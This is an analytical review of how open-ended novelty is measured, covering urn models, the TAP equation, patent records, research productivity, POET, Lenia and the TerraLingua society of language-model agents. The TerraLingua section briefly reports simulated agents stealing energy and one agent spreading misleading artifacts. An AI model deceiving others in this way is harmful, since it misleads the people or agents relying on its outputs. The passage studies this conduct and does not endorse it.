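Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, found this pattern in four kinds of record.

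| Record | β | Increase in distinct items when the record is ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Words in books | 0.45 | 2.8 times |
| Artists played on a music site | 0.56 | 3.6 times |
| Wikipedia edits | 0.77 | 5.9 times |
| Tags on a bookmarking site | 0.78 | 6.0 times |

Many of these novelties were new only to one person. A person's first edit to a Wikipedia page counted as a novelty even if a hundred others had already edited that page.

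Novelties become rarer per item in all four records, but they can still become more frequent per day. If a population doubles its output every month and β is 0.5, the number of distinct items grows by 41% a month. Anyone reporting a Heaps curve for an agent population should therefore also report how quickly it produces items.

### An urn in which novelties open further possibilities

Tria and colleagues explain the pattern with an urn of coloured balls, in which each colour represents a word, a song or an idea. The model is based on the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the "adjacent possible", which is everything one step away from what already exists. Each novelty brings more things within reach. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion* (2018) gives the example of a child learning to speak, whose first word is much easier to guess than her hundredth.

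At each step, someone draws a ball at random, records its colour and puts it back with ρ extra balls of the same colour. If that colour has never come up before, they also add ν + 1 balls, each of a completely new colour. A high ρ means that familiar things are repeated often, and a high ν means that each novelty makes many others possible.

Suppose the urn starts with N₀ balls of different colours, and D colours have come up after t draws. Each novelty uses up one unseen colour and adds ν + 1, so there are now N₀ + νD unseen colours, with one ball each. The urn contains N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρt balls in total. The chance that the next draw gives a new colour is therefore

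dD/dt = (N₀ + νD) / (N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρt).

After many draws, N₀ is too small to matter. If ρ is greater than ν, D also becomes small compared with t, and the equation simplifies to dD/dt = (ν/ρ)(D/t). D then grows as t^(ν/ρ), which is Heaps' law with β = ν/ρ. If ν is greater than ρ, new colours eventually appear at a steady rate. Substituting D = ct into the full equation gives this rate as c = (ν − ρ)/(ν + 1) new colours per draw. If ν equals ρ, D grows in proportion to t/log t, which is only slightly slower than steady growth.

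The table gives solutions of the full equation for an urn that starts with ten balls.

| Draws | Colours seen if ν = 1, ρ = 2 | If ν = 2, ρ = 2 | If ν = 4, ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 33 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 78 | 194 | 437 |
| 10,000 | 255 | 1,274 | 4,119 |
| 100,000 | 813 | 9,265 | 40,378 |

If novelties don't make further novelties possible, growth is even slower. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) describes an older urn model of this kind, in which the number of colours grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws.

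We can't use the urn model to learn whether novelty will continue, because its rules guarantee an endless supply of new colours. Its rate of discovery per draw can't rise for long, since a draw gives at most one new colour. The model also doesn't represent usefulness, because a colour can become common just by coming up early.

### Why a Heaps curve proves little

A process that never creates anything can also produce a Heaps curve. Suppose someone draws words at random from a fixed list of a million, and the chance of drawing the word ranked R is proportional to 1/R². On average, they will see about 138 different words in 10,000 draws and about 1,380 in a million. This is Heaps' law with β = 0.5, the same exponent as in the first column of the urn table. Tria and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, if frequency falls with rank as R^−α, random draws give a Heaps curve with β = 1/α.

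*Damping effect in innovation processes* (2021) points out that a standard random process, the Poisson–Dirichlet process, is a special case of the urn model. In that case, every ordering of the same draws is equally likely, and the sequence is statistically identical to random draws from a list with frequencies fixed in advance. No amount of data from such a sequence could show whether one novelty had triggered another.

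Tria and colleagues tested whether related events cluster in real records. They grouped songs by artist and Wikipedia pages by the page that first linked to them, then compared the real sequences with shuffled copies. Events from the same group were closer together in the real sequences. The basic urn model doesn't reproduce this clustering, so they added a rule that makes related colours more likely to follow one another.

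The clustering is better evidence than the Heaps curve that one novelty leads to another. But a listener who discovers a singer and then plays all her albums would produce the same clustering, even though the songs already existed. The music data in particular are better evidence of how people explore what others have made than of how they make new things.

### Combinations and the TAP equation

New colours simply appear in the urn, whereas inventors usually make new things by combining old ones. Kauffman and his colleagues represent this with the TAP equation, named after the theory of the adjacent possible. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, write it as

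M(t+1) = (1 − μ)M(t) + Σ αᵢ C(M(t), i),

where M(t) is the number of things at step t, and the sum runs from i = 2 up to M(t). C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of M, αᵢ is the fraction of those combinations that succeed, and μ is the fraction of existing things that disappear at each step.

If combinations of every size have the same success rate α, the sum becomes α(2^M − M − 1), because M things form 2^M possible groups, of which M contain only one thing and one is empty.

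If every combination succeeds and nothing disappears, two things form one combination, making three things. Three things form three pairs and one triple, making seven. Seven things form 120 combinations, making 127, and the next step gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The equation counts old combinations again at every step, but this hardly matters, because without the repeats the sequence is still 2, 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10¹⁷.

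When few combinations succeed, the total grows slowly for a long time before it rises sharply. If α is 0.01, the total takes about 50 steps to rise from two things to three, another 16 to reach four and another 6 to reach five. Each additional thing at least doubles the number of possible combinations, so each increase takes less time than the last. By step 85 there are more than ten billion things.

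### What produces the explosion

Cortês and colleagues tried several ways of slowing the equation down, starting from two things each time.

| Setting | Steps before the explosion |
|---|---|
| 1% of combinations succeed | 85 |
| 0.01% succeed | 7,800 |
| 1% succeed, and 0.1% of things disappear each step | 94 |
| 1% succeed, and 0.499% disappear | 504 |
| 1% succeed, and 1% disappear | Never |
| Each extra ingredient makes success 100 times less likely | 144 |

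Lower success rates delay the explosion but don't prevent it. A constant rate of disappearance prevents it only if the rate is above a threshold (0.5% in this example), and everything then eventually disappears. Other kinds of loss may work differently. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) mentions models in which the ageing of old elements sometimes prevents the explosion.

Large combinations aren't essential either. If inventors can combine only two things at a time and every pair succeeds, growth still becomes much faster than exponential, with totals of 2, 3, 6, 21, 231 and 26,796.

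The equation's essential assumption is that a fixed fraction of all possible combinations succeeds, however many there are. This implies that the capacity to test combinations grows as fast as their number. If inventors could test only 100 combinations per step and 1% of them worked, they would produce one new thing per step forever, even as the number of untested combinations grew ever faster. Cortês and colleagues recognise that a limited number of inventors could restrain growth, but they leave that version of the equation for later work.

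The evidence for an explosion is weak. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) argues that the equation "roughly" describes the growing complexity of molecules, living species and human tools. But choosing α can make the plateau as long as needed, so a rough fit to slow growth followed by fast growth shows little. Ordinary exponential growth also looks like a plateau followed by a sudden rise when the graph covers a long enough period. A forecasting test like the one on Lenski's bacteria would give better evidence.

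Even that test could miss an explosion. Cortês and colleagues also studied a version in which people can improve single things as well as combine them. With a 1% improvement rate and one combination in a million succeeding, the number of things grows almost perfectly exponentially for about 210 steps and then explodes at around 17, with essentially no warning in the earlier data.

### Two centuries of patents

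Patents can show how much invention depends on new combinations. The US Patent Office labels each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new. There are about 161,000 codes, one of which covers the use of certain superconductors for measuring and testing. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues counted the codes and their combinations in patents from 1790 to 2010.

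If five patents have the codes A, AB, AB, CDE and E, they contain five different codes and four different combinations. In the patent record, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations all grew exponentially until about 1870. After that, new codes appeared much more slowly, but new combinations kept pace with patents. Throughout the record, about 60% of new patents had a combination that no earlier patent had used.

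Invention therefore seems to be slowing if we count codes, whose growth is levelling off, but not if we count combinations of codes, because the number of new combinations per patent is steady. The slowdown in codes may be partly an artefact. When the patent office creates a code, it reclassifies old patents that fit, so a code created recently can appear to date from the nineteenth century.

The steady supply of new combinations is limited evidence of open-ended novelty, because the codes allow so many combinations (about 13 billion pairs and 700 trillion triples) that a person choosing at random would almost never repeat one. Youn and colleagues point out that inventors don't search at random, since 40% of patents reuse a combination. In an agent population, though, a high rate of new combinations could mean only that the agents were combining things carelessly. New combinations in patents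 are better evidence, because the law requires an invention to be useful.

New combinations may also have become narrower. Youn and colleagues call a combination narrow if all its codes belong to the same broad class. Before 1930, about half of the combinations were narrow. The share fell to about 30% after the Second World War, began rising around 1970, and has returned to about half. Inventions that draw mostly on one class can still be important. The patent on recombinant DNA, which made genetic engineering possible, had 24 codes, and 20 of them came from one class.

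The patent record doesn't support the TAP equation's assumption of a constant success rate. If patent codes are the things being combined, their number should have grown ever faster, but it nearly stopped growing while the number of possible combinations became enormous. If patents are the things being combined, their number has grown roughly exponentially, which is equally compatible with the version of the equation in which growth explodes without warning and with no explosion at all.

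### The patents that others build on

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard also applied their evolutionary activity statistics to patents. With Buchanan, in *Darwinian evolution of culture as reflected in patent records*, they analysed more than three million US patents from 1976 to 2009. They treated a citation as a kind of reproduction, so a patent's activity was the number of later patents that had cited it. Counting citations measures use more directly than the presence count that Bedau and colleagues had applied to fossils, because a patent stays on record even if nobody builds on it.

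For the neutral shadow, they created one imaginary patent for each real one. It cited the same number of earlier patents, but these were picked at random. The most cited real patents received orders of magnitude more citations than any shadow patent. The top ten all concerned inkjet printing, stents (tubes that hold blocked arteries open) or PCR (a method of copying DNA).

Citation counts can mislead, so Buchanan and colleagues adjusted them in several ways. Patents at the end of the period made about three times as many citations as those at the beginning, and some fields cite far more than others. Companies also cite themselves. When the researchers counted each self-citation as a quarter of a citation, inkjet patents fell sharply, because Canon owned most of them and had cited its own work heavily. The same three technologies remained near the top after every adjustment.

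Chance alone therefore can't explain which patents people cite, but imitation might. In the urn, some colours become very common without being better than the rest, because each draw makes the same colour more likely to come up again. Inventors might also cite a patent because others have cited it. The shadow doesn't rule this out, since every earlier patent is equally likely to be cited in it. Youn and colleagues found that older codes were not generally reused more often, which counts against simple imitation, but codes and citations may behave differently.

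Buchanan and colleagues also argued that the leading patents enabled many other kinds of invention. They gave each citation a weight of 1 + 2^d, where d runs from 0 for the most similar patents to 5 for patents in unrelated fields. The same technologies stayed at the top. But the weighted total still depends heavily on the number of citations. A patent with 1,500 citations from its own narrow category would score 3,000, and one with 90 citations from unrelated fields would score 2,970. The average weight per citation would be a better test of breadth.

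These results are good evidence that some inventions have a lasting influence that random choice can't explain. They don't show that influential inventions are arriving faster.

### More researchers for the same growth

Comparing progress with the effort behind it gives the strongest evidence against a rising rate. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define research productivity as the growth rate of some measure of technology divided by the number of researchers. For the US economy, they measure technology growth by productivity growth (the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) and estimate the number of researchers from spending on research and other intellectual property.

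| Case | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| US economy since the 1930s | Up 23 times | Down 41 times |
| Computer chips since the early 1970s | Up more than 18 times | Falling by 6.8% a year |
| Crop yields | Rising | Falling by about 5% a year |

Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but only because companies hired ever more researchers. A forecaster who looked only at chip density would have missed that growth in effort. In the economy as a whole, most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity reflects a 23-fold rise in research effort, and slower economic growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than two.

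The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Bloom and colleagues admit that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. An essay published by the OECD uses American corn as an example. From 1980 to 2008, research effort was roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Because yields were higher by the end, that steady gain amounted to 1% growth a year, down from 1.5%. Useful novelty can therefore accumulate steadily even while research productivity, measured by percentage growth, falls.

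In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute that ideas are the problem. Using data on US firms since 1977, they examined the link between research and patents separately from the link between patents and growth. Patents per dollar of research had risen. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research could expect about 2.6% more patents, and by 2016 it could expect 4.8% more. Patents were also linked to growth in sales per worker about as strongly as before, so the slowdown seemed to have another cause.

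This is a serious challenge to the claim that firms have become worse at inventing. But patents cover only some of the ideas that matter, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and the others may have become harder to find. The number of patents is also a poor measure of their value. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports that an earlier version of the study found that breakthrough patents per research dollar had tripled, while the average patent's value on the stock market had fallen. The article suggests that markets have become worse at rewarding innovative firms.

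Inventions may also become obsolete sooner than they once did. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a US Census Bureau working paper, found that the returns to research in manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, and attributed the rise to faster obsolescence and stronger rivalry between technologies. If new inventions replace old ones more quickly, useful novelties can arrive faster without accumulating faster.

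*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a forum post, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find but argues that people also get better at finding them. On this view, the slow growth of the last 50 years is an exception to a long history of acceleration. But that history doesn't show whether the acceleration came from better methods or from more inventors, and an agent population could also speed up just by adding agents.

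Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that research productivity fell in substantial part because the expanding research sector drew in less able people. They expect this effect to be temporary. A population that grew by adding identical copies of one agent would avoid it, though the copies might be more likely to try the same ideas.

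## POET and its successors: programs that set their own challenges

Avida's organisms could earn rewards only for tasks on a list that people had written, whereas human inventors find new problems as they solve old ones. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes POET, a program built at Uber AI Labs that invents its own obstacle courses while it trains simulated walkers to cross them.

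### How POET works

A two-legged walker has to cross each two-dimensional course from left to right. The agent is a neural network that controls the walker's hips and knees. It gains points for moving forward and loses 100 if the walker falls. It solves a course if the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

Each course has its own agent. A run starts with flat ground and an untrained agent, and POET then keeps doing three things:

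1. It creates courses by randomly changing existing ones. A course is a short list of settings, such as the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps and the roughness of its ground. POET tries out a copy of the parent course's agent on each new course. It discards the course as too hard if the agent scores below 50, and as too easy if the agent scores above 300. Among the rest, the most novel courses have priority.
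2. It trains every agent on its own course.
3. It tries out agents on one another's courses. If a visiting agent does better than the resident one, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

In one run, the agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle forward on its knees. At iteration 400, POET created a variant of the flat course with small stumps, where a copy of the kneeling agent often stumbled until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET copied the standing agent back to the flat course, where further training raised its score to 349. With the same amount of training, the original agent reached only 309 and never learned to stand on the flat course.

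Transfers like this one were essential. When Wang and colleagues switched them off, POET never solved a course that combined very high stumps, very wide gaps and very rough ground, although it had solved such courses in all three normal runs. Training new agents directly on POET's hard courses also failed. On three of these courses, the best scores in five attempts were 13.6, 17.9 and 39.6. The agents learned to stop in front of obstacles because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

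POET's later successes therefore depended on skills from earlier courses, which is good evidence that useful novelty accumulated. But the runs lasted at most 25,200 iterations. Every obstacle also had a maximum size, and Wang and colleagues recognised that POET would eventually reach these limits.

### Counting solved courses

A year later, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, proposed a measure of progress called the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. A course adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

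- When POET creates it, it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agents that the run has produced so far, including archived ones.
- Some agent eventually solves it.

Suppose POET creates ten courses. Old agents can already cross three easily, and no agent ever crosses another two. If the other five meet both conditions, the count rises by five.

The enhanced version also generated each course with a small neural network instead of a list of settings. The network took a horizontal position and returned the height of the ground there. Mutations could add parts to the network, so in theory it could produce any landscape.

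POET could no longer measure novelty by comparing the courses' settings, so it compared how the agents ranked on each course. For example, a walker that holds one leg in the air comes last on flat ground because it wastes energy, but it may come first among high stumps. If the agents rank in an unfamiliar order on a course, that course probably poses a new kind of challenge.

In runs of 60,000 iterations, the original and enhanced versions had similar counts at first. The original's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. The enhanced version's count kept growing almost steadily to the end, though slightly more slowly after 30,000.

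Wang and colleagues changed several things at once, but the new generator is the most likely reason for the difference, because two other changes did not seem to extend the range of difficult courses when tested with the old generator. The new way of judging novelty produced the same range with 82% more computation, and a stricter rule for transfers produced it with 20% less.

Wang and colleagues attribute the slight slowdown to harder courses needing more training, but this explanation is less certain because they didn't publish the data. They also expected the enhanced version to stall eventually, once it ran out of new landscapes that the walker could physically cross.

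### What the count leaves out

A rising ANNECS is better evidence than a rising number of courses, because it leaves out easy repeats and impossible challenges. It shows that agents are still learning to do things that earlier agents couldn't do well. However, a slightly higher stump can add as much to the count as the first stump did. *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022), which describes a later successor to POET, therefore overstates what ANNECS measures when it says that the measure intuitively captures "the amount of interesting new content".

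The generator also limits what the count can include. It can produce endless landscapes, but never a door, a tool or a second walker. An observer would never need new vocabulary to describe its courses, so the count could rise forever without any emergence in Banzhaf's sense.

The count also could not show a lasting acceleration, because Enhanced POET created courses only every 150 iterations and kept at most 40 of them active. It would have needed more resources to keep raising its rate of discovery.

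A similar count could be useful for agents that set one another programming tasks. Researchers would count the tasks that some later agent solved but no earlier agent could. They would also have to check whether the tasks were becoming more varied or only longer.

### Harder to predict, but easier to learn

Measuring surprise is one way to avoid counting every solved task equally. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by how well an observer can predict what a system will produce. The observer watches the system's outputs in order and learns from them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting output T after seeing the first t outputs. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

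- **Novelty:** for every t and every later T, there is an even later output T′ for which ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** if t < t′ < T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

In the simplest example, the error is T − t.

| Outputs seen | Error on output 4 | Error on output 5 | Error on output 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors increase along each row, because outputs further in the future are harder to predict from a fixed history, and decrease down each column, because a longer history makes prediction easier. Hughes and colleagues compare this to a student reading physics papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but each paper they read makes the later ones less surprising.

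Random noise doesn't meet the definition. If a television shows black and white dots at random, an observer who has learned that both colours are equally likely will find a frame an hour away no harder to predict than the next one, so there is no novelty. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated random patterns, the observer may keep being surprised, but the system isn't learnable because earlier channels don't help to predict later ones.

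Whether a program produces open-ended novelty depends on who is observing it. AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself, kept finding strategies that expert players found surprising and could learn from. An observer who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in its moves. An average player would be surprised sooner than an expert, but would eventually stop learning because the moves had become too strange.

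Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on how long the observer watches. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty starts to level off after about a month of training, so they call it open-ended only over that period. They expect POET to level off too, once its agents can solve every possible terrain.

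This definition handles noise well, but it barely constrains the rate of progress. In the table, the error on the next output is always 1, so each new output is as surprising as the last. Surprise can even have a ceiling. If the error is (T − t)/(T − t + 1), the first row becomes 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and so on, rising forever without reaching 1, and both conditions still hold. The definition accounts for usefulness only if the observer's measure of error does.

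Hughes and colleagues argue that a language model trained once on fixed data isn't open-ended to an observer who can learn to model the same data. It may seem open-ended to people because it covers more than they can remember. The researchers acknowledge that retraining the model or giving it new material to read weakens this argument. Both can happen in an agent population, so a frozen underlying model doesn't by itself prove that the population is bounded.

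### Trained models as judges

People can't inspect every output of a long run, so some researchers use trained models as observers. *OMNI* (2023) uses a language model to pick out interesting tasks from those an agent could learn next. The idea is that a model trained on human writing has learned something about what people find worthwhile. Hughes and colleagues cite OMNI as early evidence that this kind of guidance may work.

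Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), writes tasks as code, which allows far more variety than POET's landscapes. A model then compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and judges whether it is interestingly different.

Other researchers have used image models to search for artificial life. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) describes ASAL, a system that searches for simulations that keep producing images the model scores as new. ASAL found cellular automata (grids of cells that follow simple local rules) that its creators consider open-ended like Conway's Game of Life. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), a second model proposes new targets for the simulation to evolve towards.

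A high score from such a judge is weak evidence if the search has selected for that score. The search may have found real novelty, or images that the model merely scores as new. A judge not used in the search would be a better test. TerraLingua's language-model judge needs a similar check against other observers.

Work on Lenia shows how much the choice of test matters. Lenia is a smooth version of the Game of Life whose moving patterns can resemble living creatures. In *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, Lorantos and Spector (2025) trained a network to compress each pattern into a short code, then favoured patterns whose codes were both stable and unusual. After 2,500 generations, the codes varied 0.91% more than in populations selected only for stability, but the patterns' complexity was 1.06% lower.

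Lorantos and Spector interpret this as more exploration without pointless complexity. The differences are statistically significant but tiny, and selection had directly favoured unusual codes. The comparison also covers only the final populations, so it can't show whether novelty was continuing.

An earlier version was less encouraging when observed for longer. In *Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata*, Chan (2023) let Lenia's patterns reproduce, mutate and compete in one large world. The runs tended to have a creative phase before fast-expanding patterns took over, much like the burst and stall in Tierra. Chan suggested that conserving matter might help prevent this.

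Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, searched a version of Lenia that conserves matter. They used statistics instead of a trained judge to look for worlds with unusual combinations of evolutionary activity, compressibility and distribution of matter. Their search found a much wider range of worlds than random sampling did. When they reran some of the worlds at larger sizes, they found structures bigger than the entire original grid. The extra space allowed new forms, but this doesn't show that still larger worlds would keep producing them.

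### Can an open-ended system outgrow its measure?

Stepney and Hickinbotham (2024), in *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness*, argue that researchers should focus on the mechanisms that produce novelty rather than on quantifying open-endedness. Researchers base a measure on a model of what the system does, but an open-ended system will eventually do something outside that model, and the measure will miss it. If POET's walkers had started building bridges, for example, ANNECS could have recorded only that they were solving more courses. Stepney and Hickinbotham reached their conclusion after applying several measures to eight long runs of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry.

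Hughes and colleagues give the best reply. Their observer keeps learning, so nobody has to list the possible kinds of novelty in advance. Once researchers have chosen an observer, they can test whether a system is open-ended, for instance by asking people to predict its outputs. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that all sufficiently good predictors might eventually agree.

This answers only part of the objection, because researchers still decide beforehand what the observer sees and which errors matter, much as Bedau and colleagues had to choose their components.

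But a measure can be useful without capturing every kind of novelty. If a fixed count keeps rising, at least the kind of novelty it covers is continuing. A count that levels off is harder to interpret, because the system may have stalled or started producing something the count doesn't cover. The same ambiguity affects a proposal, described by Soros and colleagues, to look for signs that a system is not open-ended, such as a lack of novelty.

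The original POET's generator could produce only a few types of obstacle, so Wang and colleagues could tell that it had stalled. Agents that write text and code have no such obvious limit, so someone would have to read their output to conclude that they had stalled. With a complete log, researchers who noticed a new kind of output late in a run could count its occurrences from the beginning.

### Undecidability

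Some theorists look for open-endedness in the limits of prediction. A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The standard example is whether a given program will ever stop. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) describes undecidability as more extreme than chaos, because a system's long-term behaviour can remain unpredictable even if we know its starting conditions exactly.

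*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) proved that decidability puts an absolute limit on the stable growth of complexity in computable systems. A system with what the paper calls strong open-ended evolution must therefore be undecidable. The paper's measures give random strings a low complexity, so a system can't count as open-ended just by producing noise.

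Such limits exist partly because, if a short program generates a system's whole history, the program and the number t are enough to specify the state at step t. After a trillion steps, t takes up only about 40 bits, so the full description is barely longer than the program, however intricate the state looks.

*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) argues that a fixed program that uses pseudorandom numbers can seem endlessly novel to an observer inside it without being open-ended. A program that generates every possible history isn't open-ended either, because it never rejects any of them. The paper reserves the term open-ended intelligence for a process that keeps selecting one path from the possibilities.

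The theorem is of little use to a forecaster. A closed computer with finite memory and deterministic rules must eventually repeat a state, so in principle an algorithm could answer any question about its future by running it until it repeats. The theorem would therefore rule out strong open-endedness in every such machine, whether it stalled after an hour or kept producing new things for a billion years.

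López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, tried a more practical approach. They simulated networks of 100 on/off switches, each of which changed according to a random rule that depended on other switches. With fixed rules and all switches updating together, such a network always ends up repeating a cycle of states. The researchers added mechanisms that they consider close to undecidability, such as occasionally replacing the whole set of rules, and scored each run of T steps with

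Ω = Σ dⱼkⱼ / T²,

where kⱼ is the number of states in cycle j and dⱼ is the number of steps the network spends in that cycle.

Networks with fixed rules scored close to zero. Replacing the rules gave the highest scores in sparsely connected networks whose switches all updated together. But that advantage disappeared when the connections were uneven and random groups of switches updated at each step.

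López-Díaz and colleagues take their results to support the view that mechanisms like these enable sustained novelty. The score is poor evidence for this, because a network that moves through many cycles can score the same as one that stays in a single cycle. In a run of a million steps, a network that spends 100,000 steps in each of ten cycles of 10,000 states scores 0.01. So does a network that spends the whole run in one such cycle, although it produces nothing new after the first 10,000 steps.

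## TerraLingua: a simulated society of language-model agents

POET's walkers could inherit a skill only when the program copied one of them onto another course. Language-model agents can also leave written instructions for agents that don't exist yet. Several research groups have built simulated societies of language-model agents.

The best-known early example was Smallville, a virtual town that Stanford researchers filled with 25 agents in 2023. According to Cognizant's *TerraLingua Is Now Open* (2026), the agents gossiped, organised events and formed opinions without a script, but each run covered only 48 hours and no agent could die. In 2024, the company Altera ran Project Sid, with up to about a thousand agents in the game Minecraft, where they took different jobs, voted on taxes and spread a joke religion. Neither project measured whether later agents built on what earlier ones had made.

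In March 2026, researchers at Cognizant AI Lab published *TerraLingua*, a study of a simulated society in which agents die and their writing can outlast them. The researchers concluded that the society supports open-ended cultural evolution.

### How the simulation works

The world is a grid of 50 by 50 squares whose opposite edges connect. A run starts with 20 agents, each with 50 units of energy and at most 100 steps to live. Each step uses one unit, and a typical piece of food restores ten. An agent can use 50 units to produce a child, which inherits its parent's personality (a list of numbers for traits such as honesty and dominance) with random changes.

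All the agents run on the same frozen language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. At each step, the model receives a description of the nearby squares, any messages from neighbours and a short note the agent wrote to itself one step earlier. It then chooses one action, such as moving, stealing energy or writing an artifact, and can send a message to everyone nearby. The standard instructions tell agents they have no set goal.

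Artifacts are texts of up to 500 tokens, or a few hundred words. An agent in the same square can read an artifact, edit it, carry it away or destroy it. Its author decides how long it lasts, which can be forever.

The researchers compared eight conditions, with five runs of each. A run ended after 3,000 steps, or sooner if the population died out. In the core condition, food was scarce and concentrated in a few places. The other conditions each changed something:

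- Agents remembered the last 20 steps instead of one.
- Agents had no personality traits.
- The instructions gave only the rules of the world.
- The instructions urged agents to be creative.
- Each artifact cost ten units of energy.
- Agents could write artifacts but couldn't see them afterwards.
- Food was plentiful and evenly spread, and agents also had the longer memory.

The table gives averages over the five runs. The paper shows the missing values only in graphs.

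| Condition | Steps survived | Artifacts per agent | Highly novel artifacts | Deepest lineage | Complexity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 1,671 | 5.31 | 0.21% | 175 | 0.68 |
| Unreadable artifacts | 2,251 | 3.29 | 0.12% | 51 | 0.60 |
| Plentiful food, long memory | 419 | 3.70 | 1.06% | 102 | 0.63 |
| Long memory | 755 | 2.84 | – | 200 | – |
| Urged to be creative | 108 | 9.62 | 0.19% | – | 0.73 |

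Agents urged to be creative wrote the most, but they neglected food and reproduction, and their populations barely outlived the founders. The researchers concluded that culture accumulates only when agents have moderate motivation, a manageable amount to remember, and access to one another's artifacts.

### What lineage depth measures

To trace how artifacts influenced one another, the researchers gave a second language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, a record of each agent's observations and reasoning while it wrote an artifact. The model listed the earlier artifacts that each new one drew on. An artifact's lineage depth is the number of links in the longest chain back to an artifact with no ancestors. If an agent turns a list of food locations into a survival guide and another agent expands the guide, the expanded version has a depth of two.

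Lineage depth was 175 links in the core condition and 102 with plentiful food, which the researchers took as a sign that well-fed agents rarely built on earlier work. But the core populations lasted four times as long as the well-fed ones. Dividing depth by survival time gives about 10 links per 100 steps in the core condition, 24 with plentiful food, 26 with long memory alone and 2 with unreadable artifacts. This correction is crude, because lineages may deepen quickly at first and then slow down. Still, the well-fed populations may have had shallower lineages only because they died out sooner.

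A deep lineage can also consist of trivial changes. One agent noted that it had updated its journal to day 11, and each journal entry could add a link to the lineage. In a run that Cognizant describes, rival factions overwrote the same territorial marker 31 times.

Some changes were harmful. In another run, an artifact began as a vague warning of unknown dangers. Agents kept rewriting it, which deepened its lineage, but by step 35 it described all food areas as fatal, so the population starved while surrounded by food.

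Other artifacts were more clearly useful. One agent left markers to find its way around the grid, and other agents later used them to find food. Some agents combined several survival guides into a more comprehensive one. One community shared energy for more than 35 generations under a document called CollaborationStrategy01, and when an agent spread misleading artifacts, the others destroyed them. The document seems to have lasted because it was useful, though the agents defending it were preserving an old invention rather than producing a new one. The paper doesn't report what share of artifacts helped their readers, so it's unclear how common useful ones were.

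### What the unreadable artifacts control for

Reading artifacts clearly made a difference. In the condition where agents couldn't read them, lineages were much shallower and communities divided up work less often. The average maximum depth in that condition, 51, is a useful baseline. Some of the links in these lineages were probably real, because agents could remember their own writing and tell others about it, and some were probably mistakes by the model that traced them.

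But reading artifacts didn't help populations survive. Populations that couldn't read them lasted about a third longer, which the researchers attribute to agents having less to think about. With only five runs per condition, the difference could be due to chance. Even so, the survival times don't support the idea that the culture as a whole was adaptive.

A neutral shadow would show how long things last by luck, which making artifacts unreadable does not. That change leaves selection among the agents in place, so it can't show whether a survival guide became influential because it was good or because it lay near food, where many agents passed by. A shadow for artifacts could keep the number of rewrites the same but pick at random which of the available artifacts each author built on. Counting how long artifacts exist wouldn't help, since an artifact can lie unread forever.

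### A language model as the judge of novelty

A third model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each artifact's novelty from 0 to 5 by comparing it with all artifacts from earlier steps of the run. The researchers averaged five scores for each artifact. Most artifacts scored zero. In the core condition, 0.21% scored above 4.2 and another 0.19% scored between 3 and 4.2, so about one artifact in 250 was at least moderately novel.

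The high scores are not always impressive:

| Step | Artifact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Hello, I'm alive!" | 5 |
| 4 | A claim to control an area | 4.8 |
| 23 | An "Energy Sharing Hub" that offers to transfer energy | 4 |
| 369 | "I will not be forgotten" | 4 |

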